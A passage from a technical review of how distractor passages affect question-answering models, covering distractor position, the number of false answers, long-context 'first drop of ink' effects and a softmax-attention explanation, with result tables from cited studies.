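Our example is a five-sentence paragraph. For simplicity, we assume that the training paragraphs are split equally among lengths of three, five and seven sentences, which Wang and Bansal describe as typical of SQuAD.

If the training distractors always come last, Y is always 0, while X is 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability. The fifth sentence gets 1/3 for being fifth, since that is where the distractor is in a third of the training paragraphs, plus 1 for having nothing after it. The third sentence gets 1/3, because in the shortest paragraphs the distractor is third. The others get nothing. Dividing by the total, 5/3, puts 80% of the suspicion on the last sentence and 20% on the third. The same calculation for the other placements gives:

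| Place in training | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Sentence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Last | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Random | 19% | 19% | 25% | 19% | 19% |

Only random insertion spreads the suspicion almost evenly, so it gives the model very little to gain from learning positions.

Wang and Bansal used the two remaining placements, third and sixth, to test the idea. The third sentence can be the last in a short paragraph but is never the first, so they predicted that training with distractors there would help slightly more on appended distractors than on prepended ones. The sixth sentence is usually close to the end, so they predicted a large advantage. The observed differences were 2.7 points for the third position and 13.3 for the sixth.

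The formula predicts the direction of the bias much better than its size. It implies that a model trained with distractors in the middle should not discount the first or last sentence, yet that model scored over 74 with distractors in either place, more than 30 points above the regularly trained model. It must have learned to recognize distractors by something other than position. The model trained on appended distractors learned much less of this ability, and scored only 10.5 points above the regularly trained model when the distractor came first. This is probably because the distractor was always the last sentence in its training data, so position was enough to identify it, while a distractor in the middle could be any of several sentences.

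### AddDoc's two placements

Jiang and Bansal cite this result as their reason for training with random insertion. They trained four models on HotpotQA examples with four altered copies at random places, then tested them with the copies inserted at random or prepended. The one-hop baseline is the simplest of the four. The two-hop model works through the question in two steps, and the versions marked "+ evidence" also learn to pick out the sentences that support the answer. All scores are EM:

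| Model | 4 copies, random | 4 copies, prepended | 8 copies, random | 8 copies, prepended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop baseline | 37.65 | 37.72 | 34.14 | 34.84 |
| One-hop + evidence | 44.65 | 44.51 | 43.42 | 43.59 |
| Two-hop | 40.72 | 41.03 | 37.26 | 37.70 |
| Two-hop + evidence | 46.87 | 47.14 | 44.28 | 44.44 |

Prepending gives a higher score than random insertion in seven of the eight comparisons, but the two scores never differ by more than 0.70 points, and the comparisons are not independent because they share the same questions.

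Every model in this table had trained on randomly inserted distractors, the same treatment that removed the effect of position in Wang and Bansal's experiment. The table shows that the treatment also works for whole documents, but not that position doesn't matter for AddDoc in general. For regularly trained models, Jiang and Bansal report only random insertion (26.67 for the one-hop baseline with four copies), so their results don't show how prepending affects those models.

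The distractor's position might well have very little effect on a regularly trained model. HotpotQA shuffles its ten paragraphs, so ordinary training shouldn't teach a model to favor one position, and position hardly affected BSAE after training on plain SQuAD. This is a guess, though, because SQuAD is a different dataset and the distractor there was one sentence, not several documents.

Prepending also moves the evidence further back. If four copies take the first four of ten positions, the two supporting documents must fall in the last six, and their average position moves from 5.5 to 7.5. A change in the score could then come from having misleading text at the front or from having the evidence further back. If these effects are opposite, they could cancel out and leave the score unchanged.

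### Moving the distractor and the evidence separately

Most research on position in language models varies where the evidence appears. In the best-known example, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues placed the one useful document at different points among irrelevant ones. The models of that time did best when that document was near the beginning or the end.

The effect is now much weaker, at least in English. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the document with the answer 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th among 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 EM points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. With 500 questions per language, two points is about ten questions, and some gap like that would appear by chance. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points. Li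 and colleagues found that position barely affected models that reason at length before answering.

Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave Flan-T5-XL, a 2022 model, five passages for each multi-hop question. Each question needed two to four of them, and the rest were distractors. Exact match (EM) was 54.5% with the evidence first, 53.9% with it in the middle and 55.7% with it last. Putting the evidence last puts the distractors first, so prepended distractors did slightly less harm than appended ones in this test. Placing the most relevant passages last in a complete retrieval system raised EM by at most 0.3 points on three datasets.

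To tell the two effects apart, a test needs a third kind of passage to fill the remaining places, so that the distractor can move while the evidence stays put. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, ran such a test. They needed filler that does little harm by itself, and chose it with a measure from Amiraz and colleagues. A model sees one irrelevant passage and a question, with instructions to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The *distracting effect* of passage p for question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

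$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Cuconasu and colleagues used passages that scored below 0.2 as filler and passages that scored above 0.8 as strong distractors. In their first experiment, they left out the evidence and moved one strong distractor through the filler. Qwen 2.5 7B, a 2024 model, should have declined to answer, but it answered 36–44% of the time when the distractor was at either end and 28–34% of the time when it was in the middle. A distractor therefore does more harm in the positions where a model makes good use of evidence.

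They then put the evidence back and varied both positions. Qwen's accuracy, averaged over 1,500 questions from three datasets, was:

| Strong distractor | Evidence 1st | Evidence 2nd | Evidence 3rd | Evidence 4th | Evidence 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.80 | 79.00 | 79.20 | 79.93 | 82.73 |
| In 3rd place | 75.13 | 73.80 | – | 72.40 | 76.73 |
| In 5th place | 72.87 | 71.53 | 71.60 | 73.20 | – |

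With the evidence in first, second or fourth place, where both rows have a score, a distractor in fifth place lowered the score by 1.2 points more on average than one in third place. The gap between the full row averages is 2.2 points, but that comparison is unfair because a distractor in fifth place keeps the evidence out of the best position. With the evidence fourth, the distractor was slightly more harmful in third place than in fifth. Adding the distractor at all lowered the score by about six points, so for this model the presence of a strong distractor mattered about five times as much as its position.

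Three Llama 3 models were less sensitive than Qwen to the position of the evidence. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that memory may be part of the reason. Llama 3.3 70B answers 92.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, one of the three datasets, without any passages, and a model that can answer from memory doesn't have to find the answer in the text. The effect of the distractor's position was more similar across all the models.

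The effects also tend to cancel out in practice. Search engines rank both useful passages and the most distracting ones highly, so moving the top results to a favoured position gives both more influence on the answer. None of Cuconasu and colleagues' orderings differed significantly from random order with the top five passages from real searches, and only one did with the top ten, by 2.1 points.

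### Distance from the question

BiDAF and similar models take the question and the text as separate inputs and compare every word of one with every word of the other, so no sentence of the text is next to the question. A language model reads the instructions, passages and question as one continuous sequence, so the layout of the prompt determines whether an appended distractor is right beside the question or far from it.

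Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, tested this position with exam questions from medicine. Each question describes a patient and then asks for a diagnosis or something similar, with four options. They added a sentence that brings a wrong option to mind without being relevant, such as "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" where one of the wrong options is teardrop cells. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the questions and found none in which the sentence changed the correct answer. Hong and colleagues then moved the same sentence to different places in the description. The results for sentences about somebody other than the patient include:

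| Model | No distractor | First | Middle | Last, before the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 42.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.3% | 57.3% | 58.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 41.5% | 39.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 77.5% | 64.8% | 61.4% | 55.8% |

All nine models in the study did worst with the distractor last. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B far more accurate, but the gap between placing the distractor first and placing it last only narrowed from 10.6 to 9.0 points. Li and colleagues report that the position of the evidence barely affects reasoning models, but this result suggests that the same may not be true of the position of a distractor.

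Some of the gap may come from how Hong and colleagues built the test. They had another model write many candidate sentences, kept those that misled it most, and placed the sentence last in the standard version, which could have favoured sentences that work best at the end. A remark about "the patient's aunt" is also easier to dismiss when it opens the text, before any mention of a patient. This is close to Jia and Liang's original worry about prepending.

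The same study shows that keeping the distractor in a fixed position can make a crude defence look excellent. Hong and colleagues blocked a model's attention to the last sentence of every description, whatever it said. With the distractor last, as in the standard test, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 30.9 points, almost as much as blocking the known distractor (31.7). With the distractor in the middle, the same rule lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, because it usually removed real information about the patient.

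Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, found the opposite order effect, with misleading text doing more harm when it came before the correct passage. Their layout was also the opposite, as they put the question and its options before the passages. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, a passage that correctly gives the wage for 2016 is a valid distractor, while one that gives the 2016 figure for 2015 contradicts the evidence. They paired each kind of misleading passage with a correct one, in both orders, and counted how often six open models chose the wrong answer it supported. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly both without any passage and with the correct passage alone.

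| Misleading passage | Wrong figure chosen, misleading passage first | Wrong figure chosen, correct passage first |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another date, place or subject | 1.36% | 0.46% |
| False, about the right one | 38.10% | 3.91% |

When passages contradicted each other, which careful reading alone can't resolve, the outcome depended almost entirely on their order. Order made a difference of less than one point for valid distractors, but these misled the models so rarely that the difference could hardly have been larger. The models also already knew the answers to these questions, so the result may understate the effect of order on unfamiliar material.

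Both studies' results could be explained by misleading text doing the most damage when it is nearest the question. Wang and colleagues note that their layout can't distinguish this from a preference for whatever comes first. It also doesn't explain all of Cuconasu and colleagues' results. In their experiment the question came after the passages, yet a distractor was also more harmful at the far end than in the middle. *Lost at the End* (2026), a study of questions about images, found that wrong answers copied from a distractor came from the first passage 3.8 times as often as chance would predict. The passage that the search engine ranked highest had no such advantage once its rank no longer determined its place, so the preference was for position rather than the quality of the match. The image's distance from the passages didn't explain the preference either.

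*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) measures how far irrelevant text lowers a model's internal score for the right answer to a simple factual prompt. The drop was about the same whether the text came before, after or in the middle of the prompt.

Text after the question can also cause a different kind of error. When Lee and colleagues put an unrelated chat history there, accuracy fell more than with any other arrangement they tried, because models tended to reply to the last message in the chat. Replying to the wrong question is a poor measure of how well a model can tell evidence from a distractor, so they put all their distractors before the question.

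### Choosing positions for a test

When a test has one correct passage and one distractor, researchers can run it in both orders. Amiraz and colleagues did this and reported the average. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a strong distractor lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 73.7%. Averaging keeps a preference for one position from being mistaken for a difference between passages. But it also hides the kind of imbalance that Wang and colleagues found, so it is better to publish the score for each order as well.

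Ten documents have over 3.6 million possible orders, so a larger test has to sample them. *MUDDLE* (2026), a long-document test, inserts the document containing the answer at a random position but fixes the random seed, so every model gets the same arrangement. This makes comparisons between models fair, but measuring how much a model depends on position requires running the same question in several arrangements.

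Even then, the result may apply only to one prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 two documents that disagreed. The effect of their order varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headers and the amount of text the documents shared. How the prompt described the sources mattered about four times as much as their order. The preference for the first document was strongest when the two texts repeated each other word for word. AddDoc's copies repeat nearly all of a supporting document, so order could matter more for a language model on AddDoc than the small differences from 2019 suggest. Unlike the documents given to Gemma, though, an AddDoc copy doesn't contradict the original.

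## Increasing the number of distractors in a short context

In Jiang and Bansal's tests, moving the altered copies to the front hardly changed the scores, but increasing the number of copies from four to eight lowered them in every case. The table shows the same four models, which had trained on examples with altered copies. It includes their scores on the unaltered test so that readers can compare the effect of the first four copies with that of the next four. Scores are EM, and the copies are at random places except in the last column.

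| Model | No copies | 4 copies | 8 copies | Loss, none to 4 | Loss, 4 to 8 | Loss, 4 to 8, prepended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop baseline | 41.55 | 37.65 | 34.14 | 3.90 | 3.51 | 2.88 |
| One-hop + evidence | 45.12 | 44.65 | 43.42 | 0.47 | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| Two-hop | 45.71 | 40.72 | 37.26 | 4.99 | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Two-hop + evidence | 47.08 | 46.87 | 44.28 | 0.21 | 2.59 | 2.70 |

The two-hop models still beat their one-hop counterparts with eight copies, as Jiang and Bansal point out, but for the two models that learn to pick out the evidence, the gap shrinks from 2.22 points to 0.86 with random insertion and from 2.63 to 0.85 with prepending. The best model in the table is also one of those whose scores drop when the test is harder than the training.

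The baseline lost almost as much on the second step as on the first, and both models trained to find evidence lost more on the second. This is surprising, since one might expect a program already misled by four false answers to lose little from four more.

### What pure guessing would predict

A simple calculation shows why the first copies should matter most. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Imagine a reader that only matches words. In the Warrier example, it finds the true page and k altered copies, can't tell them apart and picks one at random. It is right 1/(k+1) of the time:

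| Altered copies (k) | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 8 | 11% |

The first copy alone costs 50 points. Going from none to four costs 80, and going from four to eight costs only 9.

No real model is such a pure guesser, but the proportions hold for a model that guesses on some questions only. Suppose it answers a share r of the questions correctly whatever the distractors, and guesses in this way on a share s. Its accuracy with k copies is

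$$A(k) = r + \frac{s}{k+1}$$

The first four copies then lower the score by 0.8s and the next four by about 0.089s, so the first drop is nine times as large as the second, whatever r and s are. The regularly trained one-hop baseline lost 15.65 points to the first four copies. If guessing caused that entire loss, four more copies would lower the score by another 1.7 points. Jiang and Bansal give eight-copy scores only for the adversarially trained models, so their results can't confirm this.

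The calculation also assumes that the reader chooses between places in the text. If it instead chose between different answers, and every copy said "Delhi", it would be right half the time with either four or eight copies. Jiang and Bansal don't say whether the copies of one page all get the same fake answer.

For the adversarially trained models, a ratio of nine to one is plainly wrong. They have learned to reject most of the copies, so they no longer treat every copy as an equal candidate. A better description of the baseline is that each copy has a small chance p of spoiling an answer that would otherwise be right, regardless of how many other copies there are:

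$$A(k) = A(0)\,(1-p)^k$$

The baseline's fall from 41.55 to 37.65 implies a p of about 2.4% per copy. The same p predicts 34.1 with eight copies, and the actual score was 34.14. For the two-hop model, the formula predicts 36.3, a point below the actual 37.26. With only three scores per model, a close fit isn't strong evidence for the formula. But the formula does show that if each distractor only rarely misleads a model, the score should drop by similar amounts at both steps.

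The formula overestimates the scores of the models trained to find evidence. Based on their results with four copies, it predicts that with eight they would score 44.2 for the one-hop version and 46.7 for the two-hop version, but they scored 43.42 and 44.28.

Their training is the likely cause. Most of the altered examples they trained on had four copies, so a test with eight looks less like the training data than a test with four. *Power in Numbers* (Marcus, 2024) found that the number of distractors in training matters on SQuAD too. Marcus trained ELECTRA-Small, a small model from 2020, on paragraphs with one to five AddSent-style sentences at the end. Training with one sentence did not carry over well to other versions of the test. After training with four or five, the model scored above 70 F1 on most tests with several added sentences, including prepended ones.

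Before that extra training, one added sentence had cut ELECTRA-Small's F1 from 83.9 to 29.2. A model that guessed between the right answer and one rival would have kept about half of its score, or 42. ELECTRA-Small scored lower than that, so it must often have ranked the distractor above the right answer. An AddSent sentence can match the question's wording more closely than the real evidence does, which could explain this. The first distractor can therefore lower the score by more than guessing would.

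Extra copies can also lower EM by giving a model more opportunities to produce an answer that matches none of those available. The models in Jiang and Bansal's study predict the first and last words of an answer separately, and some of their answers began in one document and ended several documents later. Jiang and Bansal suggest that the models had picked the first word from one copy and the last word from another.

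### What the eight-copy test contains

The four-copy and eight-copy tests call for four and eight copies per supporting document that contains the answer. In the Warrier question, only the page on Tata Consultancy Services mentions Mumbai, so the totals are four and eight. When both supporting documents contain the answer, the totals are eight and sixteen. According to Jiang and Bansal, this happens mostly in questions that check several facts about one entity.

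These numbers don't fit the rest of the description. The two supporting documents have to stay, which leaves eight of the ten places in a HotpotQA context. Each copy also comes with a partner, the real document that contains its new title. Jiang and Bansal state that every new document replaces an original distractor and that the total stays the same. The space needed would then be:

| Test | Supporting documents with the answer | Copies | Partners | Places needed | Places free |
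|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | One | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Four copies | Both | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Eight copies | One | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Eight copies | Both | 16 | 16 | 32 | 8 |

Only the first row works. In the ordinary case, four copies and their partners replace all eight original distractors, leaving no room for more.

Perhaps only the partners replace original distractors, and the copies are added to the ten documents. For a question with the answer in one supporting document, the four-copy test would then have 14 documents and the eight-copy test 18. In the eight-copy test, the eight partners would exactly fill the eight distractor places. Alternatively, the total may stay at ten, with the eight-copy test leaving out the partners to make room for the copies.

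The difference matters for what the 3.51-point loss means. If the context grew, the baseline had to cope with a longer text as well as more false answers. If it stayed at ten documents, the length hardly changed, but the unusual titles could have given the copies away. (The 2019 models apparently made no use of that clue.)

Later uses of the data don't establish the make-up of the eight-copy test. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, used two adversarial paragraphs for each question instead of all eight distractors. This suggests that each context had ten documents, but doesn't show how many of the eight distractors were altered copies. On the data-sharing site Hugging Face, sagnikrayc's *adversarial_hotpotqa* has a single validation file, whereas Jiang and Bansal describe four test sets. Its description, *Adversarial-MultiHopQA*,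 states that the files come from Jiang and Bansal's code but doesn't give the number of copies. It is therefore safest to read the losses from four to eight copies as the effect of a harder test whose length may also have changed.

### One rival answer or two

For a comparison in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) replaced two or four ordinary distractors in HotpotQA contexts with false paragraphs, which GPT-4 wrote to follow a slightly altered version of the question. Each context still had ten paragraphs in total.

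Half of the false paragraphs supply a wrong bridge entity, and the other half supply a wrong final answer. For example, one question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The bridge entity is the arena. In one false paragraph, the team played *playoff* games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in another, that arena has 4,500 seats. Two false paragraphs therefore add one rival answer to the context, and four add two.

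Not every question appeared in both conditions, and the two groups of questions differed in difficulty even before the false paragraphs were added. The table therefore gives each group's F1 before and after. The losses are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Two: before | Two: after | Loss | Four: before | Four: after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 47.6 | 36.5 | 11.1 | 40.9 | 26.1 | 14.7 |
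| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.9 | 50.1 | 17.7 | 68.7 | 43.4 | 25.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.1 | 53.9 | 12.1 | 72.7 | 51.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 | 56.0 | 20.6 | 78.5 | 43.1 | 35.4 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 81.0 | 66.1 | 14.8 | 85.1 | 50.7 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 | 79.9 | 7.2 | 91.1 | 77.0 | 14.1 |

These models date from 2020 to 2023. Comparing only their scores after the change would be misleading. Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 with two false paragraphs and 51.3 with four, a difference of less than three points. But the questions in the four-paragraph group were easier for it before the change, and its losses differ by more than nine points. For Llama-2-13B, comparing only those scores overstates the difference, because they differ by 10.4 points and its losses by only 3.6.

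All six models lost more F1 points with four false paragraphs than with fewer. Bhuiya and colleagues put the average additional loss at about ten points per false chain, with a range from 3.6 for Llama-2-13B to 19.6 for Longformer.

A model that purely guessed would again show a fixed ratio. It would be right half the time with one rival answer and a third of the time with two, so the first rival should lower its score three times as much as the second. Llama-2-13B, the weakest model, comes very close to this ratio, losing 11.1 points with the first rival and 3.6 with the second. For GPT-4, the second rival lowered the score about as much as the first (6.9 and 7.2 points), and for Longformer it lowered the score more. The AddDoc scores follow roughly the same pattern, in that models that reject most distractors don't show the steep early fall expected from guessing.

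I wouldn't take the comparison further, because subtracting the baseline doesn't make the two groups of questions equivalent. One group might contain more questions for which a convincing false paragraph was easy to write. The GPT-4 figures also come from only 250 examples. If those were split evenly, seven points is about nine questions.

Length can't explain the extra losses. The false paragraphs average 81 words and the original ones 96, so a context with four false paragraphs is usually slightly shorter than one with two. Invalid distractors are a slightly bigger concern, because four paragraphs create twice as many chances for a contradiction. Bhuiya and colleagues found no invalid distractors in 100 of the examples with altered names, and they discarded the 13 bad examples they found among the 132 others. Five people also answered 49 of the questions, but the answer options describe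 only one pair of false paragraphs. There is apparently no human score for questions with two rival answers, so we don't know how much the second pair would also lower a careful reader's score.

### More documents in the same length of text

Both of these tests increase the number of *false answers*. A search engine that returns more results adds documents, most of which may contain no false answer, and makes the text longer. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of length.

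Levy and colleagues used questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset whose questions each combine several simpler ones, and varied the number of documents in the context from 2 to 20. They kept the total length constant by using longer documents when there were fewer of them, and they kept the evidence in the same position. A model that struggled only with long texts should have scored the same however many documents there were.

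Most of the models did worse as the number of documents rose. The largest drop was 20% (10% in an early version of the study). The Qwen2 models from 2024 showed no consistent decline. Levy and colleagues conclude that handling several documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long context.

The experiment rules out total length as the explanation. It is less clear that the number of documents is the cause, because the amount of text about the wrong subjects grows with it. Nearly all the text in a 2-document context has to come from the supporting documents, while most of the text in a 20-document context of the same length comes from distractors.

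They also found that the extra documents helped the larger models when they were random instead of related to the question. If the main difficulty were keeping 20 documents apart, random extras should have made the task hard too. It seems more likely that the models had trouble with *hard distractors*, the ones on the question's topic, and that the number of documents mattered mainly because more documents meant more hard distractors.

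*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as the input got longer even when the irrelevant text was only blank space, which can't offer a false answer. It also fell when the model could attend only to the relevant words, and when the evidence came immediately before the question. If a test adds distractors without controlling for length, some of the loss it attributes to distraction will therefore come from length. How much comes from length in a context of only ten or twenty paragraphs is a separate question.

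### Replacing, adding and lengthening

Each way of raising the number of distractors keeps some things fixed and lets others change:

| Method | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace ordinary distractors with harder ones | Number of documents, and roughly the length | Number of hard distractors, and how many ordinary ones remain | Bhuiya and colleagues |
| Add distractors to the existing text | All of the original text | Number of distractors, total length, and often the position of the evidence | Marcus |
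| Use more but shorter documents | Total length and position of the evidence | Number of documents, and the share of text from distractors | Levy and colleagues |
| Add blank space | The evidence and the number of distractors | Total length | *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* |

Replacement is the best of these methods for measuring how much one more false answer lowers the score. It has a small bias, because each replacement also removes an ordinary distractor that might have misled the model by itself. In HotpotQA, all eight ordinary distractors together lowered the 2018 baseline's score by only four points, so removing four of them would probably raise it by about two. That is small compared with the 14 to 35 points that the models in Bhuiya and colleagues' study lost to four false paragraphs, but it is as large as some of the differences between AddDoc's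 four-copy and eight-copy scores.

Replacing documents also limits the number of distractors, since a ten-document context with two supporting documents has room for at most eight. Adding distractors avoids this limit and is more like a search engine returning more results. To tell how much of the drop in score comes from the false answers, a researcher can rerun the test with harmless filler of the same length in the same places.

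Whichever method a test uses, it should ask the same questions in every condition. Doing so would have made Bhuiya and colleagues' two groups directly comparable. The test should also include a condition with a single distractor. AddDoc goes from no distractors to four, so a model whose accuracy drops sharply at the first false answer can get the same four-copy score as one whose accuracy falls gradually.

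## Long contexts: why the first few distractors do most of the damage

Long contexts let researchers vary the number of distractors in much finer steps than AddDoc, which jumps from none to four, because 128,000 tokens can hold about a thousand short passages. Gao and colleagues kept the length of such contexts fixed and varied the share of hard distractors from 0 to 100%. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy usually fell steeply as the share rose from 0 to 10%, and much more slowly after that. They call this the "first drop of ink" effect, because a single drop is enough to contaminate water.

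### Raising the share of hard distractors

The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, and the contexts were 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K or 128K tokens long. Each context contained the evidence and filler, which at first was either one short repeated text ("The grass is green. The sky is blue...") or random Wikipedia passages. Gao and colleagues then replaced between 1% and 100% of the filler with hard distractors and shuffled all the passages. They used 200 questions for each combination of settings and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers. When they checked 400 of its verdicts by hand, they found 17 right answers marked wrong.

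These are the accuracies on Natural Questions at 128K, with the repeated text as the original filler. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | 0% hard | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 100% | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
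| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

The *drop ratio* in the last column is the part of the total loss that occurs in the first tenth of the range:

$$\text{Drop ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(0\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(10\%)}{\mathrm{Acc}(0\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(100\%)}$$

If every hard distractor did the same harm, the ratio would be 0.1. Gao and colleagues report a far higher ratio of 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B in this setting, but their published accuracies give 0.63 for that model and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B.

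With the same filler and length, the sixteen combinations of model and question set have ratios from 0.22 to 1.02, with a median of 0.67. The two lowest ratios are from Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest model. On PopQA, its score fell from 98.0% to 94.0% over the first tenth of the range and then to 80.0% over the rest, so most of the loss came after the first tenth.

The pattern is much less regular in short contexts. On Natural Questions at 4K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% with no hard distractors, 89.5% with 10% and 82.5% with nothing else, which makes its drop ratio slightly negative. The ratio also breaks down when the total loss is close to zero. On HotpotQA at 128K, with random passages as the original filler, the same model scored 49.0%, 43.5% and 48.0% at those three points. That gives a ratio of 5.5, which has no useful meaning. (With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error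 of about seven points.)

The word "drop" can also mislead, because a small percentage of a long context can be many passages. At 128K, 10% of the filler is about a hundred passages, far more than any version of AddDoc adds, and even 1% is about ten. At 4K, 10% is only about three. This suggests comparing contexts with the same *number* of hard distractors. A 4K context filled entirely with them holds about 30, as does a 128K context in which they make up 3%. On Natural Questions, the four models lost between 5.0 and 18.5 points in the short context and between 8.5 and 26.0 in the long one. Every model lost more in the long one, so surrounding the 30 hard distractors with about a thousand harmless passages did not reduce the harm.

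### How softmax divides attention

Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curve by the way language models combine information from different parts of a text. All of these models contain many components called *attention heads*. When the model is about to produce a token, each head compares a vector for the current position, the query **q**, with a vector for each token in the text, the key **k**. The result for token j is a score called a *logit*:

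$$z_j = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. The head turns the logits into weights with the *softmax* function:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

It then takes a weighted average of the information stored for each token. The weights add to 1, so any weight on a distractor leaves less for the evidence. Because of the exponential, a token whose logit is 2 below another's gets about 14% as much weight, and one whose logit is 8 below gets 0.03%.

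Suppose that the evidence has T_g tokens, all with the same logit. There are also T_d tokens of distractors, and a share p of these belong to hard distractors. The logits of hard distractors are lower than the evidence's by a margin Δ_h, and those of the filler by a larger margin Δ_e. The T_o remaining tokens, such as the instructions and the question, have a margin Δ_o. Adding up the exponentials and cancelling the common factor gives the evidence's share of attention:

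$$\alpha(p) = \frac{T_g}{T_g + (1-p)\,T_d e^{-\Delta_e} + p\,T_d e^{-\Delta_h} + T_o e^{-\Delta_o}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by T_g gives

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1+(1-p)a+pb+c}$$

where a = (T_d/T_g)e^{−Δ_e}, b = (T_d/T_g)e^{−Δ_h} and c = (T_o/T_g)e^{−Δ_o}. Gao and colleagues leave T_g out of these three constants. The form of the equation is the same without it, but the numbers it produces are not.

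Every added hard distractor that replaces filler increases the denominator by the same amount. The first increases come when the denominator is small and change the fraction a lot, while later ones come when it is already large and change it little. The second derivative confirms this:

$$\alpha''(p) = \frac{2(b-a)^2}{\big(1+a+c+p(b-a)\big)^3}$$

It is positive whenever b and a differ, so the curve is convex, falling quickly at first and then flattening. The 1/(k+1) curve in the guessing illustration for short contexts has the same shape for the same reason.

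How sharply the curve bends depends on b/a, which equals e raised to the difference between the margins. Gao and colleagues measured the margins in Llama-3.1-8B, using only the 1–2% of heads that find relevant passages. The margin was roughly 7 to 10 for filler and 2 to 3 for hard distractors, with an average difference of 5.83. A token in a hard distractor therefore gets about e^{5.83} ≈ 340 times the weight of a filler token.

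The middle columns of the table below use a simplification from Gao and colleagues, which assumes that the distractors together far outweigh the evidence even at the start. The last column is calculated without that assumption, using margins of 8.33 and 2.5, 125 tokens of evidence and 128,000 tokens of distractors, and leaving out c.

| Hard share p | (1−p) + 340p | Hard distractors' share of all attention on distractors | Attention left on the evidence, simplified | Attention left on the evidence, fuller version |
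|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 4.39 | 77% | 23% | 60% |
| 10% | 34.9 | 97% | 2.9% | 13% |
| 100% | 340 | 100% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

(Gao and colleagues print 0.99 for the filler's part in the 10% case, where they must mean 0.9. The result is 97% either way.)

In both versions, the evidence loses most of its attention in the first tenth of the range. But it starts much higher in the fuller version, with about 80% of the attention, and falls to about 48% with 1% hard distractors. These numbers are rough, because a passage's average logit hides the few words that may attract most of the attention. The difference between the margins also shrank from 8.0 with 1% hard distractors to 4.1 with 90%, so the first hard distractors had the greatest advantage over the filler, which makes the early fall even steeper.

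### Attention explains the shape, not the score

If accuracy were proportional to attention, the drop ratio would be 0.97 in the simplified version and 0.88 in the fuller one, but Llama-3.1-8B's ratio on Natural Questions was 0.58. When only hard distractors surround the evidence, the formula leaves at most 1.5% of the original attention, yet the model still answered 62% of the questions. The model may have remembered some answers from training, and a small share of attention in these heads may be enough for others.

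Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured both attention and performance in 126,473 trials on five small models. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The logarithm of the attention left on that sentence explained 35–58% of the variation in how far the model's probability for the right answer fell, while the logarithm of the text's length explained only 2–8%.

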